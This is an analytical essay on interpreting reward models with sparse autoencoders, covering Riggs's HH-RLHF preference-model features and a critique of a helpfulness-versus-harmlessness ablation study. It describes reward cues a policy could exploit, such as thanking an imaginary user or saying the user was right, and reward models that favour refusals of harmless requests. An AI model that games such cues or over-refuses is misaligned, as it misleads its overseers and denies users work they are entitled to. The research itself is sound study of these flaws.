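Riggs tested the most interesting features by writing short answers to simple questions and scoring them with the model. One feature at layer 12 is strongly active on "know" after "I don't". In one HH-RLHF pair, removing it raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's reward unchanged, so the feature had been lowering the reward of the response the rater preferred. For a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the correct answer and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the reward wherever it was active, but other differences between the answers, such as punctuation, also affected the scores.

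The model gives low rewards to repeated text. Removing one repetition feature eliminated only part of this penalty, so Riggs looked for related features and found one for punctuation after repeated text. The two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.14, compared with a typical value of about 0.016 for random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, so the features are probably related. Riggs removed both in tests with five questions and four paraphrases. This had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and no effect on the comparison answers. Some of the penalty remained even after Riggs removed a few more features.

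Several features lower the reward for parts of web addresses, such as "://" after "https" or a slash after ".com". An answer with a fake address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing the five strongest of these features did not eliminate the difference.

Other features raise the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital raised its reward. Riggs removed four features that respond to this exchange, which returned two of the altered answers to the plain answer's reward but left others above it. Saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong also raised the reward a lot. Removing three features that respond to such phrases lowered it, but not to its original level. The same happened with questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

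Ablation eliminated the difference for a few individual answers but never for a whole set of tests. Riggs also couldn't write answers that exploited the features for film titles and famous names, and suspected that these features respond to list items instead.

The missing part of the effect may come from features that Riggs didn't remove or from the SAEs' reconstruction error, which was especially large at layer 20. To check whether the error contributes, one could run the model on an SAE's reconstruction with all its features intact. Suppose a phrase raises the reward by 4 points in the original model but by 2.5 points with the reconstruction. The SAE would have lost 1.5 points of the phrase's effect, and removing features couldn't account for them. Riggs suggested training SAEs to preserve reward differences as well as activations. Beigi and colleagues later did something similar by adding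 the error in the reward to their training loss.

### What the selection of pairs leaves out

The 2,000 pairs make up about 1.3% of the data, and Riggs acknowledges that the search could miss many features that matter elsewhere. The search could also make the selected features look more reliable than they are. If a feature lowers the reward a lot, a pair will often have a large positive gap when the feature is active on the rejected response, but rarely when it is active on the chosen one.

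Suppose that the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and that a web address lowers a response's reward by 2 points. The top 1.3% of pairs have gaps above about 5.5. When only the rejected response contains an address, the mean gap rises to 3 and about 11% of pairs exceed 5.5. When only the chosen response contains one, the mean gap falls to −1 and fewer than 0.1% do. HH-RLHF has 940 pairs of the first kind and 199 of the second, so the selected sample would contain about 100 of the first kind and probably none of the second. Someone who saw only this sample would conclude that raters always reject responses with web addresses.

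This calculation assumes that Riggs selected pairs with large positive gaps. If large negative gaps also counted, the sample would include some of the pairs the model misranked by the widest margins, which would help find the features that cause its errors. In either case, the sample contains almost none of the close pairs, where a small effect can change which response scores higher.

The invented prompts give good causal evidence that a phrase can change the reward, because everything else stays nearly the same. But they are all under 100 tokens and don't include conversations with several rounds, whereas HH-RLHF includes conversations of hundreds of tokens. A phrase that dominates the reward for a six-word answer may matter much less in a long one.

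### Superficial features and simple counts

In the comments, the essayist Gwern called the features "very superficial". Gwern argued that a reward model should not penalise a response just for containing a web address, because language models have memorised many useful ones. Gwern asked whether SAEs can only find simple features and miss more complex computations that correct for them, or whether preference learning is "really just that dumb".

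Riggs thought this model was probably "very dumb" and would be surprised if the preference model behind ChatGPT had the same problems. The post is also selective, because Riggs chose features that seemed interesting to write prompts about. Riggs notes that many others looked related to helpfulness, such as features for correct grammar or staying on topic.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist counted two strings in the training split of HH-RLHF to look for the source of the superficial features. The first two columns of the table give the counts, and the other columns are calculated from them.

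| String | Only in the chosen response | Only in the rejected response | How often the rule "this string is bad" is right | Log-odds | Most the rule can add to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% | 1.55 | 0.24 points |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% | 0.33 | 0.02 points |

The last column compares the rule with guessing. For web addresses, the rule applies to 1,139 of the 155,000 pairs, or about 0.7%. It gets 940 of them right, while guessing would get about 570. The extra 370 correct pairs are 0.24% of all pairs. If the model already ranks some of these pairs correctly for other reasons, the rule adds even less.

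Given these counts, the model plausibly learned to penalise web addresses from its training data, but the penalty can explain very little of its overall accuracy. A reward model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly is 15 points better than guessing, and the two rules together account for at most about 0.26 of those 15 points. The rest must come from other features, so these two are weak evidence that preference learning as a whole is crude.

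A rare string can still have a large effect on the reward when it appears. If nothing else distinguished the responses, penalties of 1.55 for a web address and 0.33 for "I don't know" would minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. In Riggs's example, the "I don't know" feature lowered the reward by 1.23, nearly four times the penalty calculated from the count. This doesn't show that the penalty is too large, because Riggs looked at the texts where the feature had the most effect.

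Bai and colleagues noticed that the workers liked broken links, and some of the 199 pairs may reflect this, but responses with links lost far more often than they won. This might be because the links were useless or because they appeared in responses that were bad for other reasons. Deleting the links and asking raters to compare the responses again would distinguish these explanations.

### The missing baseline

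Another commenter asked whether the SAEs had found anything that a person couldn't have found by reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and editing a response to test the guess. The commenter said that people at AI companies already do this and have found strong spurious cues such as length.

Riggs answered that SAEs can suggest hypotheses and also help isolate an effect. For example, a researcher who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also remove the punctuation at the end of a sentence. If the SAE has a feature for that punctuation, the researcher can see that the edit changed both. The argument is reasonable, but the study didn't compare the two approaches. Riggs lists as future work a baseline without this kind of search, such as simple classifiers trained directly on high and low rewards.

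The string counts suggest that a simpler method than an SAE, automatically counting every common string, would find the cue for web addresses but could easily overlook "I don't know". If a string were equally likely to appear in chosen and rejected responses, the difference between its two counts would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. The difference for "https://" is 741, or 22 standard deviations. The difference for "I don't know" is 65, or 3.3 standard deviations, and about 30 of 32,000 unrelated strings would differ by at least that many standard deviations through chance alone.

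*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) uses SAEs to describe preference data directly, without deciding in advance which properties to look for. It would be useful to compare such a description with Riggs's features. If a property predicts the raters' choices but removing its feature doesn't affect the reward, the model hasn't learned to use that feature. The model has learned something the data don't support if a feature affects the reward without predicting the raters' choices.

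To test the SAEs fairly, researchers would give two groups the same reward model and the same amount of time, but give only one group the SAEs. Each group would list edits that it expected to change the reward, and the researchers would try these edits on new responses. The SAEs would be worth the effort if they led to more correct predictions, or to predictions that the other group had missed.

### What the two mean gaps imply

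Riggs gave three reasons for the crude features: HH-RLHF is inconsistent, GPT-J is too small to have very complex features, and the preference model "doesn't separate chosen vs rejected very well". As evidence of the poor separation, Riggs reported a mean reward gap of 1.04 over about 156,000 pairs. The model was not trained on the first 20,000 pairs, and the mean gap over the other 136,000 was 1.36.

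Neither figure determines the model's accuracy, and a mean gap of 1.04 isn't even small for data this noisy. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs and opinion is equally divided in every pair, with about 75.5% of raters preferring the more popular response. A perfectly calibrated model would then score the popular response 1.13 points higher. The chosen response is the less popular one in 24.5% of pairs, so the mean gap would be

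0.755 × 1.13 − 0.245 × 1.13 ≈ 0.58

The reported mean gap is nearly twice as large. Riggs may be right that the model separates poorly, but the mean gap doesn't establish it.

The two figures together imply something stranger about the 20,000 pairs that the model did not see in training. Their mean gap should be

(156,000 × 1.04 − 136,000 × 1.36) / 20,000 ≈ −1.1

Because the reported means are rounded, this result could be anywhere from about −1.2 to −1.06. Across that range, the model would have scored the rejected response more than a point higher than the preferred one on average. A model that had learned nothing useful for these pairs should have a mean gap near zero.

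The model may really have reversed the ranking on these pairs. For example, the first 20,000 pairs could be mostly harmlessness comparisons, and a model that had mainly learned to reward helpfulness might give a higher score to the response that complies with a harmful request. Swapped labels in that part of the data would have the same effect. Even then, the model may have misranked only a minority of the pairs, because a few very large negative gaps could pull the average down.

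The two averages may also cover different sets of pairs. Riggs removed the longest conversations before scoring, and gives the size of the dataset as 155,000, 156,000 or 160,000 in different places. If the averages used different filters, subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the mean for the first 20,000 pairs. The filter would need a large effect, though. For the first 20,000 pairs to have a mean gap of zero, the total of all gaps would have to be about 23,000 points higher. If that difference came from 5,000 pairs, each would have to account for about 4.5 points.

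One of the reported figures could be wrong. Replacing either 1.04 or 1.36 with 1.19 would bring the mean gap on the first 20,000 pairs very close to zero. Scoring these pairs again and reporting their accuracy as well as their mean gap would show which explanation is right. It would also give a better measure of separation than 1.36, which comes from pairs the model saw in training.

### How to test the explanations

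nostalgebraist asked how the model handles training pairs in which an influential feature points to the wrong response. The 199 pairs where only the chosen response contains a web address are a good place to look. Suppose that, without any penalty for addresses, the model's gaps on all 1,139 relevant pairs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how a penalty would change its accuracy.

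| Penalty for a web address | Accuracy when only the rejected response has one (940 pairs) | Accuracy when only the chosen response has one (199 pairs) | Accuracy on all 1,139 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1.55 | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2% | 83% |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same whether the penalty is moderate or so large that the model almost ignores everything else. Accuracy on the 199 pairs differs between these two cases, and 199 pairs are enough to measure it to within about 7 points.

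The first of nostalgebraist's explanations is that the model never learned these exceptions and confidently ranks them wrong. Its accuracy on the 199 pairs would then be close to zero, with large negative gaps. If its accuracy is much higher, it must either score the chosen responses higher for other reasons or apply the penalty less strongly to them.

Other features may counteract the penalty. In that case, the web-address features should be about as active in the 199 pairs as in the 940. Removing the web-address features should raise the rewards of the chosen responses, and removing the features that counteract them should lower those rewards. These results would partly confirm Gwern's suggestion that more complex features compensate for simple ones.

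Alternatively, the supposed web-address feature may respond to something more specific, such as an address in a reply that doesn't answer the question. It would then be less active in the 199 pairs than in the 940, even on similar addresses. Researchers could test this by putting the same address in relevant and irrelevant replies and comparing how strongly the feature activates.

The model might also rank the exceptions correctly using information that the SAE doesn't capture. Nostalgebraist considered this unlikely. If it were true, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any features, would lower accuracy on the 199 pairs much more than on other pairs. Repeating the test with SAEs at several layers would help, because one layer's SAE may miss information that another's captures.

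The last explanation is that the model scores ordinary responses sensibly but scores Riggs's invented ones badly. To test this, researchers could delete the web addresses from real HH-RLHF responses, add the same addresses to invented responses, and compare how much the reward changes in each case. If an address lowers the reward by 1 point in a real response and 5 in an invented one, testing on invented responses makes addresses seem more important than they are in real ones.

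Riggs thought this explanation was the most likely one for the thank-you test because, as far as Riggs knew, no assistant response in the dataset contained that exchange. Searching the dataset for the phrase would check this. If it never occurs, the model was never directly trained to score it. Such responses still matter if a policy can learn to write them, and another commenter took Riggs's results as a reason to keep policies close to the language model they started from.

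Researchers can run many of these tests with existing SAEs. Riggs has published SAEs for the preference model on Hugging Face, under the account Elriggs. *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, provides SAEs trained on HH-RLHF for other reward models, including the seven-billion-parameter Beaver model at layers 4, 12 and 20. Repeating the search on a model with known accuracy would show whether the penalties for web addresses and "I don't know" are specific to the model Riggs studied.

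## What can be concluded when separation is weak

Riggs and Brinkmann found features that change a preference model's reward, but that model may be a poor guide to what raters chose. How much this matters depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. A tempting line of reasoning has three steps:

1. The feature changes the reward.
2. The reward tracks people's preferences.
3. Therefore, the feature represents something that people like or dislike.

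Weak separation doesn't affect the first step. If removing the web-address feature raises the reward of responses that contain web addresses, that remains true no matter how badly the model ranks responses. But the second step fails, so the conclusion no longer follows.

### How much of the reward reflects preferences

It is possible to estimate how badly the second step fails. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and ask how much of the variation in their reward difference depends on which one the rater chose. For a model with a standardised gap of d, the share is

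share = d² / (1 + d²)

The d² term comes from the model's consistent tendency to score chosen responses higher, and the 1 comes from everything else that makes the gaps differ. If the gaps are normally distributed, the share from d² is 6% for a model with 60% accuracy, 22% at 70% and 62% at 90%. Searching for the features that most affect a weak model's reward will therefore tend to turn up ones that have little to do with the raters' choices. Some of the remaining variation may reflect differences in quality that the raters missed.

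The conclusion doesn't follow for an accurate model either, because the second step is about the reward as a whole and the conclusion is about a single feature. A reward can track preferences well on average and still contain a few features that work against them.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. A model trained to predict random numbers from 20 other random numbers had nothing to learn, but it overfitted its small training set. Two standard measures of importance then gave different results. The first measures how much each input changes the prediction, and it correctly showed that the model relied on several inputs. The second measures how much worse the predictions on new data get when an input is shuffled, and it correctly showed that none of the inputs helped. Measuring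 the change in reward after an ablation is like the first method, and measuring the change in accuracy is like the second.

Molnar and colleagues point out that interpretation methods describe the model, but people often use them to learn about the process that produced the data. For that purpose, an interpretation can't be better than the model. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well the interpretation fits the model. Errors of either kind can make a conclusion about the data wrong. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues say that interpretations of inaccurate models especially need checking by other means, such as a new experiment. They also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data or the model changes slightly.

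Sensible feature descriptions can't replace such checks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) covers the extreme case of a network that has learned nothing and so can't separate good responses from bad ones.

### Explaining a correct ranking

A more modest claim is that a feature explains why the model ranked a particular pair correctly. In a weak model, that ranking may be correct only by chance. Suppose a model reliably ranks 20 of 100 pairs correctly and ranks the other 80 at random. On average it gets 60 right, and 40 of those, or two thirds, are right by chance. For a model with 90% accuracy, the same reasoning gives one ninth.

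To tell whether a feature helps a reward model recognise good responses, one has to remove it from many pairs and count the ranking changes in both directions, because in any single pair the feature can decide a ranking that is correct only by chance. If removing a feature makes 10 correct rankings wrong and 9 wrong rankings correct, the feature decided 19 rankings but improved accuracy by only one pair. Someone who looked only at the 10 rankings that became wrong would think the feature was important for recognising good responses.

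### A study of helpful, harmless and mixed models

HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers can train a reward model on either part or on both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small models this way. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each size three times on each part and three times on the mixture. They tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

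Their main behavioural finding is that the mixed models often do worse than the specialised ones, which they attribute to a tension between the two objectives. This is true of individual tasks, but the results look different when tasks that require opposite behaviour are combined. XSTest, a part of RewardBench, includes dangerous requests, where refusal is the better response, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, where refusal is the worse response. The table shows how often each kind of model scored the refusal higher.

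| Training data | Refusal scored higher, dangerous requests | Refusal scored higher, harmless requests | Average accuracy on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 8.6% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 75.0% |

The harmless models rate refusals above answers almost regardless of the request, and the helpful models almost always rate answers higher, so each gets a very high score on one task and a very low score on the other. Only the mixed models distinguish the two kinds of request to any useful extent.

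Accuracy far below chance indicates a strong preference, as does accuracy far above it, so the harmless models' rewards aren't close to random even though their accuracy averages 52%. These models separate refusals from answers extremely well, and a feature that represents refusal could explain most of their behaviour on pairs with one of each. But that feature would explain little about how people decide when a refusal is appropriate.

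A similar explanation may apply to the harmless models' advantage over the helpful ones on adversarial tests in which the worse response looks attractive. On one of these tests, the harmless models scored 74% and the helpful ones 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes models more robust to deception. But the harmless models also got only 18% of the pairs right in AlpacaEval Easy, where a strong language model's answer is paired with a much weaker one's. A model that simply gives lower scores to responses that look helpful would produce both results.

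The paper also measures "retention", the share of responses judged correctly by at least one specialised model that the mixed model also judges correctly. Retention averages 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.62 for harmlessness, which the paper takes as a sign that the mixed models lose much of what the specialised ones learn. But whenever two models disagree on a pair, one of them must be right, so if they have opposite preferences, at least one will be right on nearly every pair. Retention is then close to the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, for example, retention is 0.68 and accuracy is 64%.

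The mixed models' scores cluster closer to zero than the specialised models' scores, even where the mixed models rank responses correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as worse calibration and lower confidence. But zero has no special meaning for a reward, and smaller gaps between preferred and rejected responses can also be better calibrated. If refusals are preferred in half of the training data and answers in the other half, a model that can't always identify which standard applies should produce small gaps.

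### Opposing neurons or a weaker signal?

To find the neurons behind each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova ran each model on the data for its own objective and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity. They then set the activity of these neurons to zero. In the harmless models, this lowered accuracy on the harmlessness tasks by about 13 points on average and slightly raised it on the helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, it lowered accuracy on the helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on the harmlessness tasks by 5. They conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and inhibit the other.

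The paper's tables also support the simpler explanation that ablation weakens whatever preference the model had. On AlpacaEval Easy, ablation moved both kinds of model closer to 50% accuracy, raising the harmless models from 17.8% to 35.4% and lowering the helpful models from 87.4% to 69.0%. The harmless models' improvement need not mean that the harmlessness neurons had been suppressing an ability to recognise helpful answers, because these models still preferred the worse answer in most pairs after ablation.

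The same thing happened on nearly every task. The paper reports 75 average results, one for each combination of 25 tasks and three kinds of training data. The next table groups them by how far accuracy was from guessing before the ablation. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the five four-way tasks from RewardBench 2 (factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions and safety) and 50% on the other 20.

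| Accuracy before ablation | Number of results | Average change, in points | Results that ended closer to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 points below guessing | 9 | +18.3 | 9 |
| 10 to 30 below | 10 | +11.0 | 10 |
| Up to 10 below | 13 | +1.0 | 8 |
| Up to 10 above | 9 | −4.1 | 6 |
| 10 to 30 above | 19 | −12.4 | 18 |
| More than 30 above | 15 | −25.7 | 15 |

Ablation moved 66 of the 75 results closer to chance accuracy, and the other nine all started within about 10 points of it. The starting distance from chance correlates at −0.95 with the change in accuracy, and a typical ablation removed a little over half of that distance. On the four-way safety task, where guessing gives 25%, ablation moved both groups of models towards that level, lowering the harmless models' accuracy from 69.7% to 39.8% and raising the helpful models' from 11.1% to 18.6%.

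Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because accuracies near 0% or 100% can hardly become more extreme. But an accuracy of 18% could rise to 80%, and one would expect such a rise if the harmlessness neurons had been masking a working ability to judge helpfulness. Only eight of the 75 results crossed chance level, and none ended more than 3.2 points beyond it.

The two changes on AlpacaEval Easy are also about equally large as proportions of the standardised gap. If gaps are normally distributed, the harmless models' standardised gap went from −0.92 to −0.38 and the helpful models' from 1.15 to 0.50, so about two fifths of each remained. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor would leave every ranking unchanged, so the ablation must have shrunk the average gap relative to the spread of the gaps.

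A general weakening also explains why the changes in the helpful and harmless models mirror each other. On 23 of the 25 tasks, one kind of model starts above guessing and the other below, so anything that moves both towards guessing will raise one accuracy and lower the other. On XSTest, the ablated harmless models prefer the refusal 27 points less often for dangerous and harmless requests alike, which lowers their accuracy on the dangerous requests and raises it on the harmless ones. Their preference for refusals has weakened, but they are no better at distinguishing requests that should be refused from those that shouldn't.

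Individual models differed widely from these averages. The ablation hardly affected the harmless version of GPT-2 large, but it reversed the preference of GPT-2 medium, which preferred the answer for 6% of harmless requests before the ablation and 71% after it. Weakening alone can't explain this reversal. Inhibition isn't a convincing explanation either. Removing an inhibition could reveal a hidden preference for helpful answers, but the same ablation also made GPT-2 medium prefer wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems, reducing its accuracy from 76% to 23%.

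### Random neurons, separate groups and patching

Tanwar and Atanasova found that removing random neurons did less damage than removing the ones they selected. This shows that the selected neurons matter more, but not that they represent an objective. The random neurons were less active on average, and a fairer control would remove neurons that are as active as the selected ones on unrelated text. The paper also reports the random ablation only on the models' own test data, so readers can't check whether removing random neurons causes the same drift towards guessing on the 25 tasks.

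Accuracy depends heavily on the replacement value. On the models' own test data, it ranged from 48% to 68% with the neurons set to zero, and from 7% to 79% with each neuron set to its average activity. Tanwar and Atanasova chose zero because it gave more consistent results. The 7% figure is suspicious because reversing that model's rankings would give an accuracy of 93%, far above the label ceiling for HH-RLHF. Counting tied scores as errors could explain it.

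The ablations in the mixed models are more informative. Tanwar and Atanasova removed the neurons selected for both objectives, those selected only for harmlessness, and those selected only for helpfulness, one group at a time. The first row of the table gives accuracy before ablation, and the other rows give the change in points.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks | XSTest, dangerous requests | XSTest, harmless requests |
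|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% | 87.3% | 62.3% |
| Selected for both | −10.0 | −4.4 | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

If the two groups of neurons inhibited each other's objective, removing the helpfulness neurons should make the mixed models better at harmlessness, and removing the harmlessness neurons should make them better at helpfulness. On average, neither happened. The one sign of opposition is that, without the harmlessness-only neurons, the mixed models more often preferred an answer to a harmless request, which moved their accuracy further above guessing. A similar test in RM-Bench gave an even larger rise, from 55% to 65%. These neurons therefore push the mixed models towards refusals, but the effect is much smaller than in the main ablations and mostly shifts the balance between refusing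 and answering.

Removing the neurons selected for both objectives did the most damage, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the tension arises in those neurons. But this group contains the neurons that are most active on both kinds of text, and it may also be the largest. They report a 50% overlap between the neurons selected for the two objectives, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Since each set contains 10% of all neurons, the shared group would be twice as large as either group selected for only one objective. However, they also say that the shared neurons are under 5% of the total, which would mean an overlap of at most 33%, barely more than the 30% they found for random selections.

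In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They copied the activity of the shared neurons into a mixed model, first from a helpful model and then from a harmless one, and recorded whether the two patches moved accuracy on each task in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On the harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, so there is no clear effect. They conclude that the shared neurons contain incompatible information from the two objectives.

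The result for harmlessness is probably real, since none of the eight tasks had a positive score. But one source model nearly always prefers refusals and the other almost never does, so some of their neurons must account for that difference, and copying those neurons into a third model should push it in opposite directions. The experiment shows that part of the difference between the specialised models lies in their most active neurons, but not that the two objectives compete inside the mixed model, where training on both datasets may have given the same neurons a different role. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a change of a tenth of a point counts as much as a change of twenty points.

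### Missing features and larger models

Failing to find a feature for, say, factual accuracy in a weak model also doesn't show that the model doesn't represent it or that the preference data can't teach it. The model may still represent it, because an SAE finds only some of the possible features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features, so a feature missing from one may well appear in another.

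The second inference fails because a larger model may learn from the same data what a smaller one could not. Tanwar and Atanasova's SmolLM2 models are a good test of this, since all three sizes were trained on the same preference data.

| Parameters | Specialised models on their own test data | Mixed model on its own test data | Mixed model on XSTest, average of both kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
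| 135 million | 70.3% and 70.6% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| 360 million | 72.8% and 72.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% and 73.8% | 73.2% | 83.1% |

The largest mixed model is much better than the smallest at distinguishing appropriate refusals from inappropriate ones. Someone who studied only the smallest might have concluded that HH-RLHF is poor training data for this.

The table also suggests that findings about weak models may not carry over to better ones. Training on both objectives lowers accuracy by about 6 points in the smallest SmolLM2 model, 4 in the next and 1 in the largest, so the conflict that the study set out to explain has almost disappeared at 1.7 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models don't show this trend, but their largest version is also no more accurate than the smallest. The conflict may persist inside the largest SmolLM2 model with little effect on its accuracy,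 but an explanation of the loss in smaller models may still not apply to it.

### Similar training, different values

Even accurate reward models can have different features. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 put variants of "love" at the top, while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first. Their lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. The Gemma model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

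The reward models also ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models order a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors do so about 65% of the time. The visitors weren't a representative group and also saw pictures, so the lower agreement with them partly reflects a different task. The disagreement between models is harder to explain, because they all scored the same texts.

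Much of this variation comes from the language model that each reward model started from. In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, using the same preference data and training settings. When ranking words, the Gemma models favoured those for relationships, such as "love" and "family", while the Llama models favoured those for individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability". In training on about 77,000 preference pairs, this difference was largest at the start, narrowed over the first third and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, the Gemma and Llama models became close after about 100,000 pairs, but models built on Qwen still differed from them.

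The original language models showed the same leanings in the probabilities they gave these words, before they were trained as reward models. A feature that raises the reward for "freedom" may therefore have nothing to do with the raters. If the preference data rarely involve a choice between freedom and love, training on them won't remove the feature, and a test set of similar pairs won't reveal it. One-word answers are an unusual test. The 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses, but only in ones an algorithm had constructed to get extreme scores.

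Reward models can differ even when they share an architecture and training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 25 medium-sized models averaged 68.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. But when two models from different copies of T5 each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Random picks would disagree 94% of the time, so the models do share a good deal, but their similar accuracies don't show how much they differ.

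*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward heads on the same data and the same frozen Gemma model, so that only the head varies. The variance of the ten rewards for a single response averaged more than 4 in all four sections of RewardBench, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance may come from different prompt offsets, so the variance of the reward gaps would be a better measure. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small penalty that keeps the rewards for each pair centred on zero.

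Murdoch and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on models with different seeds to see which features are stable. But a stable feature can still be a mistake that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models to cancel out their individual errors, but policies trained on the combination still learned to overuse formulaic answers because all five models rewarded them.

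### When a weak model's features still matter

So far, the aim has been to learn about people's preferences. Someone who plans to train a policy on the reward model needs only the first step of the argument. If thanking an imaginary user raises the reward, the policy may learn to do it, whether or not any rater would approve. For this purpose, a poor reward model is more worth examining than a good one because it probably has more such flaws. Murdoch and colleagues make the same exception for audits, where describing the model correctly can matter more than its predictive accuracy.

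Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies learn the errors of the particular reward model they are trained on. As training went on, the reward models' scores for the policy's responses increasingly diverged, which suggests that the policy was learning to produce responses that its own reward model scored highly, rather than ones that all the models did. Some flaws could also cause harm beyond poor answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that "Black people" ranked around 200th in the human votes but around 6,600th, on average, in the reward models' rankings. They suspect that training data mention such groups mostly in rejected responses. An auditor needs to know about this effect even if it doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

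Low accuracy may also come from the labels rather than the model. Tanwar and Atanasova's specialised models match 69% to 75% of the choices in their own parts of HH-RLHF, which is near the top of the estimated range for the label ceiling, so they may have learned these raters' standard about as well as the labels allow. Their poor results on other benchmarks show that the standard doesn't carry over. The second step of the argument must therefore be stated for particular raters and prompts. The harmless models' reward may track how crowdworkers judged attempts to provoke harmful responses, but it clearly doesn't track what people want from an assistant.

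High accuracy doesn't validate a method of interpretation. In the two accurate reward models that Nadaf analysed, the contributions of layers did not predict the effects of patching. Only an intervention can establish a causal effect on the reward, and separation determines what we can learn about preferences from that effect.

The table lists the evidence that different claims need and how weak separation affects each of them.

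| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of weak separation |
|---|---|---|
| The feature changes this model's reward. | Removing it changes the reward more than removing other features that are equally active. | None |
| The feature affects which response the model prefers. | Removing it changes the reward gap between responses to the same prompt. | None |
| The feature helps the model rank responses correctly. | On new pairs, removing it makes more correct rankings wrong than wrong rankings correct. | Many correct rankings are luck, so the test needs more pairs. |
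| People like or dislike what the feature represents. | Raters compare responses that differ only in this property. | The reward is poor evidence, so the claim rests on the new ratings. |
| Two groups of neurons oppose each other. | Removing one group improves the other objective beyond guessing, and removing equally active neurons does not. | Any damage to a strong but wrong preference can look like opposition. |
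| The preference data can't teach a missing feature. | Larger models trained on the same data also lack it, according to several SAEs and direct tests of behaviour. | The model may simply be too small. |
| Other reward models have the same feature. | The same intervention works in models with other seeds, sizes and base models. | The feature may be a flaw that better models don't have. |
| A policy will exploit the feature. | The property becomes more common when a policy trains on the reward. | None, and such flaws are more likely |
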